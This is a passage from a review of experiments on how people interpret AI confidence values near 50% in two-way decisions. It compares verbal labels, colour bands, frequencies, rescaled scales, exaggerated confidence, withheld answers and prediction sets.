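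In the 2020 income experiment, people were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75% of the time. The AI was more accurate than people even when its confidence was lowest, though by a smaller margin. Always deferring to the AI would have helped people in this experiment, even at "5 times out of 10". People trusted the AI slightly less at low values, which was understandable but, if anything, probably made their decisions worse. Zhang and colleagues found that showing the confidence values did not improve final accuracy.

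In the film study, participants made the opposite mistake: they accepted far too many of the system's combinations, only half of which were right. With the confidence values alone, they accepted 67% of the wrong combinations and rejected 18% of the right ones, so wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by almost four to one. The ratio was nearly as high without the values, so showing them didn't cause the excessive acceptance or correct it.

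Doctors can also follow bad advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists AI ratings of mammograms, some deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports another experiment, in which clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw inaccurate AI predictions.

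In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, radiologists gave the AI little weight. One possible reason is that a doctor can simply adopt the AI's category for a mammogram but has to combine a probability with their own estimate. The tasks and the AIs also differed, so the comparison doesn't establish that this is the reason.

When the system's answers are often wrong, there is therefore more evidence that people wrongly give way than that they wrongly reject advice. When the system is more accurate than the person, wrongly rejecting its advice does more harm. People may also reject advice too readily when a screen labels it "low confidence". If a 52% value is calibrated, the person and the system rely on independent clues, and the person's own confidence is reliable, the arithmetic favours keeping one's own answer, and someone who misreads the value is more likely to give it up. Whether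 people actually do so at 52% is unknown, because none of these experiments reports how often people changed their answers at values that close to 50%.

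## Verbal labels and colour bands

A screen could add a word or a colour to a confidence value so that readers don't have to work out what 52% means. A search tool might write "slightly confident" next to "surgery" or turn the confidence bar yellow. Labels can change people's answers a lot, but a discouraging label can make people reject good advice. If one colour covers too many values, it can make 52% look like 75%.

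The main experiments on labels and colours used tasks with five or six possible answers, and the best-known research on probability phrases is about climate reports. Any conclusions about values near 50% in yes-or-no decisions are therefore inferences from this research.

### What a low label does to people's answers

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people tried to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They first answered alone. They then saw an AI's answer with a statement, in Italian, that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and they could change their own answer. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the 20 puzzles, or 50%, compared with about 26% for people working alone in a pilot study.

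The researchers used words instead of percentages partly because studies differ on what the percentages mean. They point out that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium.

The labels were a poor guide to whether the AI was right. On 15 puzzles, the AI was labelled either highly or slightly confident. The label matched the quality of the advice on eight of them, where the AI was highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong. On the other seven, the AI was highly confident and wrong or slightly confident and right. Seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where the label matched, but by only 2 points on the other seven.

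Fregosi and colleagues measured how often people rejected right advice by looking at cases in which a person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. They took the share of these cases in which the person ended up wrong and the share in which the person ended up right, converted both to odds, and divided the first by the second. A result above 1 means that people stayed wrong more often than they corrected themselves. The measure of following wrong advice works the same way for people who started with the right answer, and a result below 1 means that most of them kept it.

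When the AI was slightly confident, the result for rejecting right advice was 5.96. This result exaggerates the difference because it divides one set of odds by another. By the formula, the number of people who rejected the advice for every one who took it lies between the square root of the result and the result itself, or between 2.4 and 6.0 here. So between 71% and 86% of the people given this advice stayed wrong. The table gives the same conversion for the other results.

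| The AI's stated confidence | Following wrong advice | Gave up a right answer | Rejecting right advice | Stayed wrong despite right advice | Usefulness of the advice, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 32–40% | 0.53 | 35–42% | 2.48 |
| Moderate | 0.07 | 7–21% | 1.44 | 55–59% | 2.24 |
| Slight | 0.14 | 12–27% | 5.96 | 71–86% | 1.87 |

The labels were associated with large differences in behaviour. People followed wrong advice most often when the AI's confidence was high, and they rejected correct advice most often when its confidence was only slight.

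The most relevant comparison is between the two lower labels, slight and moderate. Qu and colleagues thought that some people took 50% to mean "somewhat confident", which is close to the moderate label, and a corrective word would move them towards something like the slight label. In the puzzles, people rejected right advice far more often with the slight label than with the moderate one. They were not clearly better at rejecting wrong advice, since chance could explain the difference between the results of 0.14 and 0.07.

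In this experiment, rejecting the advice greatly reduced the chance of a right answer, because a random guess among five answers is right only 20% of the time, while the AI was right half the time. In a yes-or-no decision, tossing a coin instead of following a calibrated 52% answer loses only two right answers in 100. But if the same label also covered values up to 70%, ignoring an answer at 70% would lose 20 in 100. A discouraging label therefore does fairly little harm at 52%, as long as it doesn't also cover much higher values.

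The size of the effect is uncertain, because every participant saw the same label with the same puzzle. The puzzles on which the AI was right but only slightly confident may have had unusually tempting wrong answers. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that differences in puzzle difficulty could have affected the results.

### A colour scale that starts at 0%

In an earlier experiment, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues asked 201 people to identify the plants and animals in 32 pictures (*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, 2023). Each picture came with six possible names, and the AI's suggestions appeared in order from most to least probable. About half the participants also saw the probability of each name, as a number and as a coloured bar.

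Participants who saw the probabilities chose the right name 57% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw only the ordered list. Seeing the probabilities did not significantly increase participants' confidence in their answers. Neither group did better than the AI's top suggestion, which was right for 59% of the pictures. The numbers and colours always appeared together, so the colours may have added nothing to the improvement.

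The bars were green from 76% to 100%, yellow from 51% to 75%, orange from 26% to 50% and red from 0% to 25%. These ranges suit a choice among six names, where a name at 52% has a lot of support and can reasonably share a colour with one at 75%.

In a yes-or-no decision, the same ranges would hide the most important difference. Answers at 51% and 75% would both be yellow, although the first is right about as often as a coin toss and the second is right three times in four. Orange and red would almost never appear, because the system's answer can't have a confidence value below 50%. A reader who knows the scale also includes orange and red could easily take yellow for a fairly good result.

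The colour boundary at 50% causes another problem if the screen shows both answers. "Surgery, 51%" would be yellow and "not surgery, 49%" would be orange, so the two answers would look different even though the split is almost even. An increase from 51% to 75% for surgery would not change either colour.

Users may already treat 50% as a line between good and bad. Subramanian and colleagues mention a 2005 experiment in which people wanted more information when a system's confidence was below 50%. With a yes-or-no system, people who follow that rule would never ask for more information. A colour change at 50% would encourage them to keep following it.

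### A phrase for the middle of the scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a fixed list of phrases for probabilities. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "about as likely as not" as 33% to 66%, "likely" as 66% or more, and "very likely" as 90% or more. It also allows "more likely than not" for anything above 50%.

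An answer at 52% is both "about as likely as not" and "more likely than not". But in a yes-or-no decision, "more likely than not" would fit every answer above 50%, including one at 98%, so a reader would learn almost nothing from it about how sure the system is.

The panel also separates confidence from probability. It rates confidence from "very low" to "very high" by the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading these ratings as probabilities. Authors can therefore have high confidence that something is about as likely as not. An AI display that calls 52% "low confidence" uses the word differently, and a reader could think the system had little evidence. That would be wrong for the patient whose test results had raised the probability of a rare condition from 1% to 52%.

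The guidance tells authors not to use "about as likely as not" when they don't know how likely something is. This separates a probability of 50% from "fifty-fifty" in the sense of having no idea. The phrase would fit a calibrated 52%, because that is a real probability.

Readers do not reliably understand probability phrases as intended. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 people sentences from a climate report and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. Some participants saw only the phrases, some could also look up the panel's definitions in a table, and some saw a range of percentages next to each phrase.

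When the sentences gave no percentages, people's readings were too close to 50%. The panel uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10%, but the median reading was 33%. With percentages next to the phrase, the median fell to 17%. Across the four main phrases, adding percentages reduced the share of readings outside the panel's ranges from 53% to 41%.

The experiment included a sentence with "more likely than not" but none with "about as likely as not". Participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the authors could have meant. Of the 132 people who saw no percentages in the sentence, just over half gave a range that went below 50%, even though the phrase rules out those values.

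Later studies support putting percentages next to the words. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than intended, and adding percentages brought their readings closer to the definitions. This survey also left out the phrase for the middle of the probability scale.

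Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, asked students and park visitors in Britain and China to give a percentage for each of the seven probability phrases used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, shown without a surrounding sentence. Among the Chinese participants, the median estimate for "likely" was 50%, the same as for "about as likely as not". Chinese users who see these phrases on a screen could therefore think an answer at 75% is no more likely to be right than one at 52%. The British students told the phrases apart better, but only 37% gave all seven percentages in the panel's intended order.

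In all this research, numbers clarified vague words. A confidence value near 50% is already exact, and a verbal label would have to correct how people read it. Results from climate reports can't show whether that works. A reader who sees "about as likely as not (52%)" might take the phrase as an explanation of the number, or might ignore the phrase and still see a number a little over half of 100.

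### Where to put the edge

When a colour or label covers a range of confidence values, readers can only estimate the exact value, and a wider range allows larger errors. Suppose a reader sees only a yellow bar, knows that yellow means 51% to 75%, and has no reason to think any value in that range is more likely than another. Their best guess is the midpoint, 63%. If the actual value is 52%, that guess is 11 points too high.

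The table shows the same calculation for other ranges, including those from Qu and colleagues' film study and Meyers and colleagues' study of cat and dog labels.

| Values that share a colour or phrase | Where the range comes from | Middle of the range | Error at 52%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | Sentence highlighting in the film study | 55% | +3 |
| 50–66% | "About as likely as not", for the likelier answer | 58% | +6 |
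| 51–75% | Yellow bars in the picture study | 63% | +11 |
| 50–80% | Yellow borders in the cat and dog study | 65% | +13 |

The two widest ranges would create an error almost as large as the 14 points in Li and Steyvers's model. Colours meant to prevent the misreading could therefore cause it in people who had understood the percentage correctly. Also showing the percentage would avoid this for readers who look at it.

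A phrase can be more informative than a colour covering the same range, because its wording can suggest a particular value. Someone who takes "about as likely as not" literally will read it as 50%, which is only two points off if the AI's confidence is 52%. The error is larger near the top of the range. At 65%, the same reader's estimate is 15 points too low.

A cutoff at 60% seems a reasonable compromise for yes-or-no decisions. Below it, at most 60 answers in 100 are right, so a reader who treats them all as coin tosses is never more than ten points off. A lower cutoff, such as 55%, would make the label more accurate but put 56% under the same label as better-supported answers. The climate panel can call its boundaries "fuzzy", but a program has to give each value one label, so wherever the cutoff is, two almost equal values on either side of it will get different labels.

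Budescu recommends basing each word's range on how people already use the word. He reports that ranges based on Americans' answers matched about 40% of interpretations by people in Australia and Britain, compared with 26% for the panel's own ranges. He also recommends ranges that do not overlap, unlike the panel's, in which everything "very likely" is also "likely".

If people would call 52% "moderate" because they think the scale starts at 0%, basing the ranges for verbal labels on how people use the words would build that misreading into the display. Designers could avoid this by asking people to choose a word for "right 52 times out of 100" instead of "52% confident". They could also ask which values people would describe as close to a coin toss, since that phrase compares the value with 50%.

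### Labels on chatbot answers

Chatbots can put their uncertainty into words more easily than classifiers can, and researchers have begun to compare words with numbers in chatbot answers. *When Should I Trust This?* reports an experiment in which 5,151 American adults each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medication. Depending on the group, the answer came with a label of high or low confidence, a confidence value of 85% or 30%, wording that expressed more or less certainty, a list of sources, or nothing.

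The chatbot's stated confidence made only a small difference to how accurate people rated its answers. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), answers averaged 3.77 when the chatbot expressed high confidence and 3.62 when it expressed low confidence. This difference did not vary significantly between labels, percentages and wording. Taken literally, 30% confidence means that the answer is probably wrong, but the average rating for low confidence, with all formats combined, was still on the "accurate" side of the scale.

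This seems to conflict with the puzzle experiment, where people tended strongly to reject advice with a low label. The difference may be because people in the chatbot experiment only rated an answer and had none of their own. They also saw a full explanation, which could have persuaded them whatever the label was. A bare "surgery, 52%" has no explanation, though the reader can judge the article itself.

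The two studies also point to different designs. Trust in the chatbot fell more after a confident wrong answer than it rose after an unconfident right one, and the researchers suggest that cautious labels may be better. But people in the puzzle experiment most often ignored right answers that had cautious labels. The better design depends on whether wrong answers or missed right answers do more harm.

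Users may still prefer numbers to words. Most of the eight people interviewed for the same chatbot study preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, although some found "high" and "low" labels sufficient for simple questions. That apparent exactness doesn't help users who don't realise that the confidence scale for a yes-or-no decision starts at 50%.

A chatbot's instructions may also define what "moderate" means. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the prompt asks the model for a number from 0 to 100 and describes 70 as "moderately confident", so 52% falls well short of moderate on that scale. According to the paper's title, the number reflects how committed the model is to its answer more than how often it is right. If so, a clear label would only make a bad estimate more convincing, which is a reason to check a chatbot's number before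 turning it into a word.

### A label that mentions a coin toss

None of these studies tested a label such as "close to a coin toss" on near-50% values. Campbell's study gives the idea some indirect support, because participants used the confidence scale much more sensibly for a real coin toss than for a choice between two pictures. The label may therefore help people understand values that they misread as percentages.

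The wording could matter as well as the range. Dhami and Mandel, who study how people communicate uncertainty, note that probability words can have a positive or negative direction, so they can convey more than uncertainty. For example, "slightly confident" points towards the answer, while "very unsure" points away from it. "Close to a coin toss" favours neither direction, which suits 52%, although readers could also take it to mean that the system guessed without analysing the article.

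Researchers could test this by showing people "surgery, 52%" with no label, with the label "slightly confident" or with the label "close to a coin toss", and asking how many of 100 such answers they expect to be right. Different people should see different labels on the same case, which would remove the main weakness of the puzzle experiment. The test should also include 60% and 75%, because a label that lowers people's estimates at 52% is of little use if it also makes them distrust answers that are more likely to be right.

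How much the label could achieve depends on the cause of the misreading. The label should help people who think the scale starts at 0%, since they would learn from it what 50% means. People who understand the number but believe the AI is more accurate than its stated confidence may keep their high estimate regardless of the label.

Even a label that people understand perfectly would be wrong for some systems. After balanced training, a score of 52% for a rare topic can mean that the answer is probably wrong, and the label should reflect that. Where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, an accurate label could still lead to a bad decision. A patient who reads that a cancer diagnosis is close to a coin toss might think the result is not worth following up.

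## Frequencies, changed scales and withheld answers

Designers can add a word or a colour to 52%, but they can also express it as a count, put it on a different scale, alter it to suit the reader or withhold the AI's answer. Researchers have tested most of these options in yes-or-no decisions, but have rarely looked separately at values just above 50%.

### Right in 52 of 100 similar cases

The search tool could replace "surgery, 52%" with "right in 52 of 100 similar cases, wrong in 48", which shows the reader how many mistakes to expect. This wording also makes it hard to read 0 as "no idea", because a system that is right in 0 of 100 cases is always wrong.

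Cao, Liu and Huang tested frequencies in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*. They showed 50 people without medical training 15 photos of skin lesions and asked whether each was cancerous or benign. Participants answered, rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI classified 12 of the 15 correctly. Each participant saw one of four displays: the AI's answer alone, or with an uncorrected percentage, a calibrated percentage or a calibrated frequency.

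People switched to the AI's answer more often when the AI was more confident, but only if its confidence was shown as a frequency. When it was shown as either kind of percentage, it had no measurable effect on how often they switched.

| Display | Cases in which person and AI first disagreed | More switching when the AI was more confident? | Switches to a wrong AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence value | 76 | No | 8 of 18 |
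| Uncorrected percentage | 91 | No | 12 of 24 |
| Calibrated percentage | 105 | No | 14 of 23 |
| Calibrated frequency | 103 | Yes | 12 of 21 |

Frequencies did not stop people from adopting wrong answers, as the last column shows, but they did affect how sure people felt. When a person and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, the person's confidence rose by 13 points with no confidence value and by 10 with the uncorrected percentage, but fell by 2.5 with the frequency. When people had first disagreed with the AI and ended up right, their confidence fell by 13 points with the calibrated percentage. It rose by 1 both with the frequency and with no confidence value, so in those cases the frequency only avoided harm that the percentage seemed to do.

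About a dozen people saw each display, so the 103 disagreements in the last row come from very few people. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) say the evidence that frequencies are better than probabilities is inconclusive. They base this on the same skin experiment, not on new data.

The experiment also had almost no data on low confidence values. The AI's lowest confidence before calibration was 64%, for a benign lesion that it classified as cancer. Only six participants had first called that lesion benign, so only six could switch to the AI's answer.

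The wording was more complicated than "right in 52 of 100". At 52%, participants would have read that in 100 similar samples the AI would predict 52 to be benign, and that 27 of those 52 would actually be benign. Someone who compares 27 with 26, half of 52, can see how close the answer is to a coin toss, but someone who compares it with 100 could think the answer is probably wrong. The sentence also describes an AI that gives similar cases different labels, 52 one way and 48 the other. A system with a threshold of 50% would give all 100 the same label and label 52 of them correctly.

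The simpler wording "right in 52 of 100 similar cases" might have a different drawback, because it sounds like a track record. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan in which people relied more on an AI when they saw any figure for its accuracy, even 50% in a two-way decision. That figure described the AI's overall accuracy, not a single answer, but the result suggests that people can treat even chance-level accuracy as a reason to rely on an AI.

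The income experiment by Zhang and colleagues showed participants frequencies near 50%, such as "5 times out of 10", but did not compare them with percentages. We therefore don't know whether people would have responded differently to "52%".

### A scale that starts at 50%

A confidence bar that starts at 50% would be almost empty at 52%, but still labeled 52%. Rescaling confidence so that a coin toss is 0% would also change the number to 4%.

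In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year and to rate their own confidence on a slider from 50% to 100%. The slider ruled out the answers below 50% that were so common in Campbell's study of image judgements. The researchers also told participants that anyone less than 50% confident might want to flip their prediction, which explains why such answers make no sense.

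All the participants used the same slider, so the experiment doesn't show whether the slider changed what they meant by a number. Suppose someone feels "half sure" on a scale where 0% means "no idea", which corresponds to a 75% chance of being right. They will answer correctly if they choose the middle of the slider, which is 75%, but the slider won't help if they go by the number and choose 50%. A reader of the confidence bar could make the same mistake by looking at "52%" and ignoring the almost empty bar.

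Changing the number to 4% would help that reader but could badly mislead others. In a yes-or-no decision, they could easily read "surgery, 4% confident" as a 96% chance that the article is not about surgery. Anyone who had learned the flipping rule from Ma and colleagues would then answer "not surgery".

A reader who mistakenly flips answers given at 52% confidence loses only four right answers in 100, but the loss is much larger at higher values. If the 50–100% range is rescaled to 0–100%, every confidence value below 75% becomes less than 50%. An answer that is right 70 times in 100 would then appear as "40% confident", and a reader who flipped it would be right only 30 times in 100.

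The starting line from Li and Steyvers's dot experiment suggests that many people would make this mistake. On that line, people shown 4% would expect an accuracy of about 17%, and they would expect any answer with a true value below about 65% to be more likely wrong than right. But someone who already takes 0% to mean "no idea" would read 4% as intended, so displaying it would correct some readers' mistake and cause a worse one for others.

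Calling the rescaled value "4 more right than wrong in 100 answers" might prevent the confusion, because that phrase can't be mistaken for a probability. Readers would still find it hard to compare with their own confidence, since 70% confidence corresponds to 40 on that scale. If the reader and the AI both use a scale from 50% to 100%, the reader can compare 70% with 52% directly.

Another possibility is a line with "not surgery" at one end and "surgery" at the other. At 52%, a marker would sit just to the right of the centre, where it's hard to mistake for moderate support. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used a line like this for both people's answers and the AI's advice, and told participants that the midpoint meant they were uncertain. However, they used the same line with every group because they were testing the effect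 of deliberately misplacing the marker.

### Exaggerated confidence

Vodrahalli and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when an AI appears more confident than it is. Participants answered questions with two possible answers about paintings, photos of cities, sarcastic comments and people's incomes. They placed a marker on the line, saw the AI's marker and could then move their own. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time, which participants knew, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

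The researchers first used the answers of 246 people to model how people respond to advice. One part of the model predicted whether a person would move their marker at all, which happened about half the time. The other part predicted how far they would move it. The researchers then looked for the change in the AI's confidence that would give the best final answers according to the model. They considered changes of the form

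displayed log-odds = α × original log-odds + β,

where the log-odds are for the answer the AI favours, and neither α nor β can be negative. The AI's answer therefore stays the same. A higher α makes the displayed confidence rise faster, and β raises the lowest value that the AI can show. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, no displayed value is below 73%, and a true 52% becomes 75%.

The best β was large, so even advice barely above 50% appeared much more confident than it was. This display would cause the error that the other displays are meant to prevent for an answer at 52%.

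Exaggerated advice nevertheless improved people's decisions overall. With 50 new American participants for each type of question, it led to higher final accuracy on nearly all types. In Britain, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement across the two countries combined is unlikely to be due to chance.

The benefit probably came from persuading people to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were. For paintings, people were right 64% of the time on their own and the AI 90% of the time. In a further test with paintings, the researchers showed some people the same confidence, about 98%, with every answer, so the value didn't show which answers were uncertain. Averaged over people's initial levels of confidence, their accuracy still rose by 29 percentage points, about as much as with the exaggerated values and ten points more than with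 the accurate ones. When the AI's confidence is 52%, however, people gain little by following it.

The paper's theory also supports this. In one simplified case, people follow the AI only when it is at least ten points more confident than they are. The best strategy is then to exaggerate some values but leave those between 45% and 55% unchanged, because overstating such uncertain advice does more harm than good. The fitted formula can't do this, because β raises every value.

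Correcting the misreading would require a change in the opposite direction. If people read confidence values as Li and Steyvers's starting line predicts, a system would have to display 32% to make them expect 52%. The screen would then show "surgery, 32%", which means the other answer is more likely. Every true value below about 65% would likewise be displayed as a number below 50%. The changed numbers would also mislead anyone who reads percentages correctly.

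Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that altered confidence can mislead users, and they do not recommend their method for practical use. An altered number can be used only for the decision it was tuned for. For example, a researcher who keeps only articles with at least a 70% chance of being relevant would keep one with a true value of 52% if the screen showed 75%. Readers who later learned which answers were right might also stop believing the numbers, and the experiments did not account for this.

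### Confidence matched to the reader's own

A system can also adjust its confidence to the reader without making the number false. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez did this in their card game, where players saw only some of the cards in each pile.

Their method is based on what they call alignment, which means that red cards should not become less common when both the player and the AI become more confident that a card is red. Without alignment, a player who sensibly gives more weight to higher confidence will sometimes make the wrong choice. The researchers reduced alignment in one group by choosing which cards players could see. Among piles with the same AI confidence, those with more red cards tended to look less red. In the worst case, red was 20 percentage points less common even though both confidence values were as high or higher.

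To reduce the problem, the researchers had another 302 people play under the same conditions. They sorted these players' rounds into four groups by the player's initial confidence and divided each group into five by the AI's confidence. They then replaced the AI's confidence with the average share of red cards in the matching rounds. New players stated their own confidence before seeing the adjusted value.

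Suppose the tool gives many medical articles a 52% chance of being about surgery. Of these articles, 35% of those that readers thought were not about surgery actually are, compared with 65% of those that readers thought were. With the adjustment, the tool would show 35% to readers who thought an article was not about surgery and 65% to readers who thought it was. Both numbers are true frequencies, unlike the exaggerated values, but two readers who disagreed about an article would see different numbers.

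The adjustment reduced the largest alignment error from 20 to 12 points. With it, players chose the pile's more common colour about 2 percentage points more often, whether their first guess had been right or wrong. The evidence for this improvement was strong after a right first guess but weak after a wrong one. After a wrong first guess, players in the groups where alignment was good from the start did at least 15 points better, but they had seen different cards.

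The adjusted value already includes the reader's own opinion, so a reader who combines it with that opinion counts the opinion twice. The method also requires a record of many similar decisions with known answers, and readers have to state their confidence before they see anything.

The card game could provide evidence about the misreading. In every group with unadjusted values, each player had four rounds in which the AI's confidence in red was 46 or 54. After exclusions, 249 players in these groups completed nearly 1,000 such rounds, stating their own confidence before and after seeing the AI's. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez did not analyse these rounds separately, but their data are public, so someone could check whether a 54 raised players' confidence in red by more than it should have.

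### Withholding the answer

When the value is close to 50%, the tool could hide it, leave out the label and ask the reader to decide, with a message such as "The system can't tell whether this article is about surgery." Readers then couldn't mistake 52% for moderate support.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested a similar message on a yes-or-no question, whether a photo from an automatic wildlife camera contained an animal. They used only photos that an AI system had passed on to humans because it was less reliable on them. Each of the 198 participants judged 80 photos, 20 with each of four messages.

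| Message | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer | about 56.5% |
| The AI deferred, and its answer | about 59% |

People did best when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its answer. The researchers suggest that this message made people expect a difficult photo and concentrate harder, although the study did not measure response times. Adding the AI's answer removed most of the benefit. This is a reason to leave out an uncertain answer instead of showing it with a warning.

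The AI's answers were bound to be of little use, because the researchers chose photos on which it was right exactly half the time. Compared with no message, seeing only the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the answer was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the answer was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, showing the answer would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right more than 63% of the time. It was right on 57.7% of all the photos it had deferred, so showing its answers on those would still have lowered accuracy slightly. If it were right 52% of the time, showing them would lower accuracy by about 1.5 points.

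Wrong answers had more influence because people and the AI tended to find the same photos difficult. When the AI was right, people had often chosen the same answer already, so it had fewer mistakes to correct. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the result to hold for every task. Participants saw no confidence values, so the experiment didn't test how they would have interpreted "animal, 52%".

Withholding an answer can also cause problems if people read the missing answer as a "no". In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour and colleagues asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with severe breathing problems. An AI rated how likely each of three causes was, and a patient could have any combination of them. Some clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of ratings that were likely to do harm.

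For these conditions, clinicians made the right treatment decision 55% of the time. That was five percentage points higher than when they saw the bad ratings, but seven points lower than without AI. They failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI, but did not give unnecessary treatment more often. Before they started, the clinicians had to confirm they understood that a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the condition. Some may still have taken it that way, or paid more attention to the conditions for which they saw a rating. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had.

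About 89% of the withheld ratings were wrong, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose them. A tool that withholds answers at 52% confidence can't use the correct answers to choose, and slightly more than half of the answers it withholds will be right. But the risk of a missed "yes" seems just as relevant. An article can have several topics, and if the screen lists "mortality" and "complications" but not "surgery", readers will assume the article is not about surgery. To prevent this, the tool would have to list surgery as undecided.

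Even a clear message removes information that some readers need. For example, it would hide a 52% chance of cancer from a patient who should have a biopsy.

### Showing both answers

The tool could instead list both possibilities, "surgery or not surgery". Researchers call such a list a prediction set, meaning every answer the system can't confidently rule out. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites experiments in which prediction sets made people more accurate. When there are many possible answers, a set can narrow the choice, for example from ten topics to two. In a yes-or-no decision, a set with both answers rules out nothing, so it can only indicate uncertainty.

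Showing both answers may be enough to prevent the misreading. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes one way people might use a set, by treating all its answers as equally likely. A reader who did this would give "surgery" a 50% chance when the true value was 52%, an error of only two points. The error grows if the tool also shows both answers at higher confidence values. To guarantee that at least 90% of its sets contain the right answer at every confidence value, the tool would have to show both answers whenever its confidence was below 90%.

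Markus and colleagues asked 104 people to choose the right reply to customers' emails from eight templates, which an AI had ranked. About half the participants saw the AI's score for each template as a decimal, and the rest saw a traffic light. For one email, the choice was close to a yes-or-no decision, because the top two templates scored 0.57 and 0.43. Both had a yellow light. The template that scored 0.43 was correct, and 45 of the 51 people who saw traffic lights chose it, compared with 35 of the 53 who saw numbers.

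Two equal lights may have prompted people to read both replies more carefully. But they also hid a small difference in scores that would usually have pointed to the right answer, though here it pointed to the wrong one. For another email that the AI got wrong, the top template scored 0.50 and had a yellow light, while the correct one scored 0.24 and had a red light. This time, fewer people chose correctly with lights (43 of 51) than with numbers (51 of 53). Each email had the same scores for everyone, so the difficulty of particular emails could also have affected these results.

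### The displays compared

The table includes a verbal label for comparison. A display counts as tested only if people used it for two-way decisions with values just above 50%.

| Display | What the reader sees at 52% | Main risk | Tested near 50% in two-way decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal label | "Close to a coin toss" | Readers reject better answers with the same label | No |
| Frequency | "Right in 52 of 100 similar cases" | It sounds like a good track record | Yes, as "5 times out of 10", but not against percentages |
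| Bar from 50% to 100% | An almost empty bar and "52%" | Readers look only at the number | No |
| Rescaled number | "4%" | Readers choose the opposite answer | No |
| Line between the two answers | A marker just past the centre | It gives no exact value | Not analysed separately |
| Exaggerated confidence | 75%, if α and β are both 1 | The number is false | Not analysed separately |
| Confidence matched to the reader | A value that depends on the reader's own confidence | Readers count their own opinion twice | Not analysed separately |
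| No answer | "The system can't tell" | Readers take it for a "no" | Partly: the AI was right half the time, but showed no confidence values |
| Both answers | "Surgery or not surgery" | It hides small but useful differences | Partly: one email with scores of 0.57 and 0.43 |
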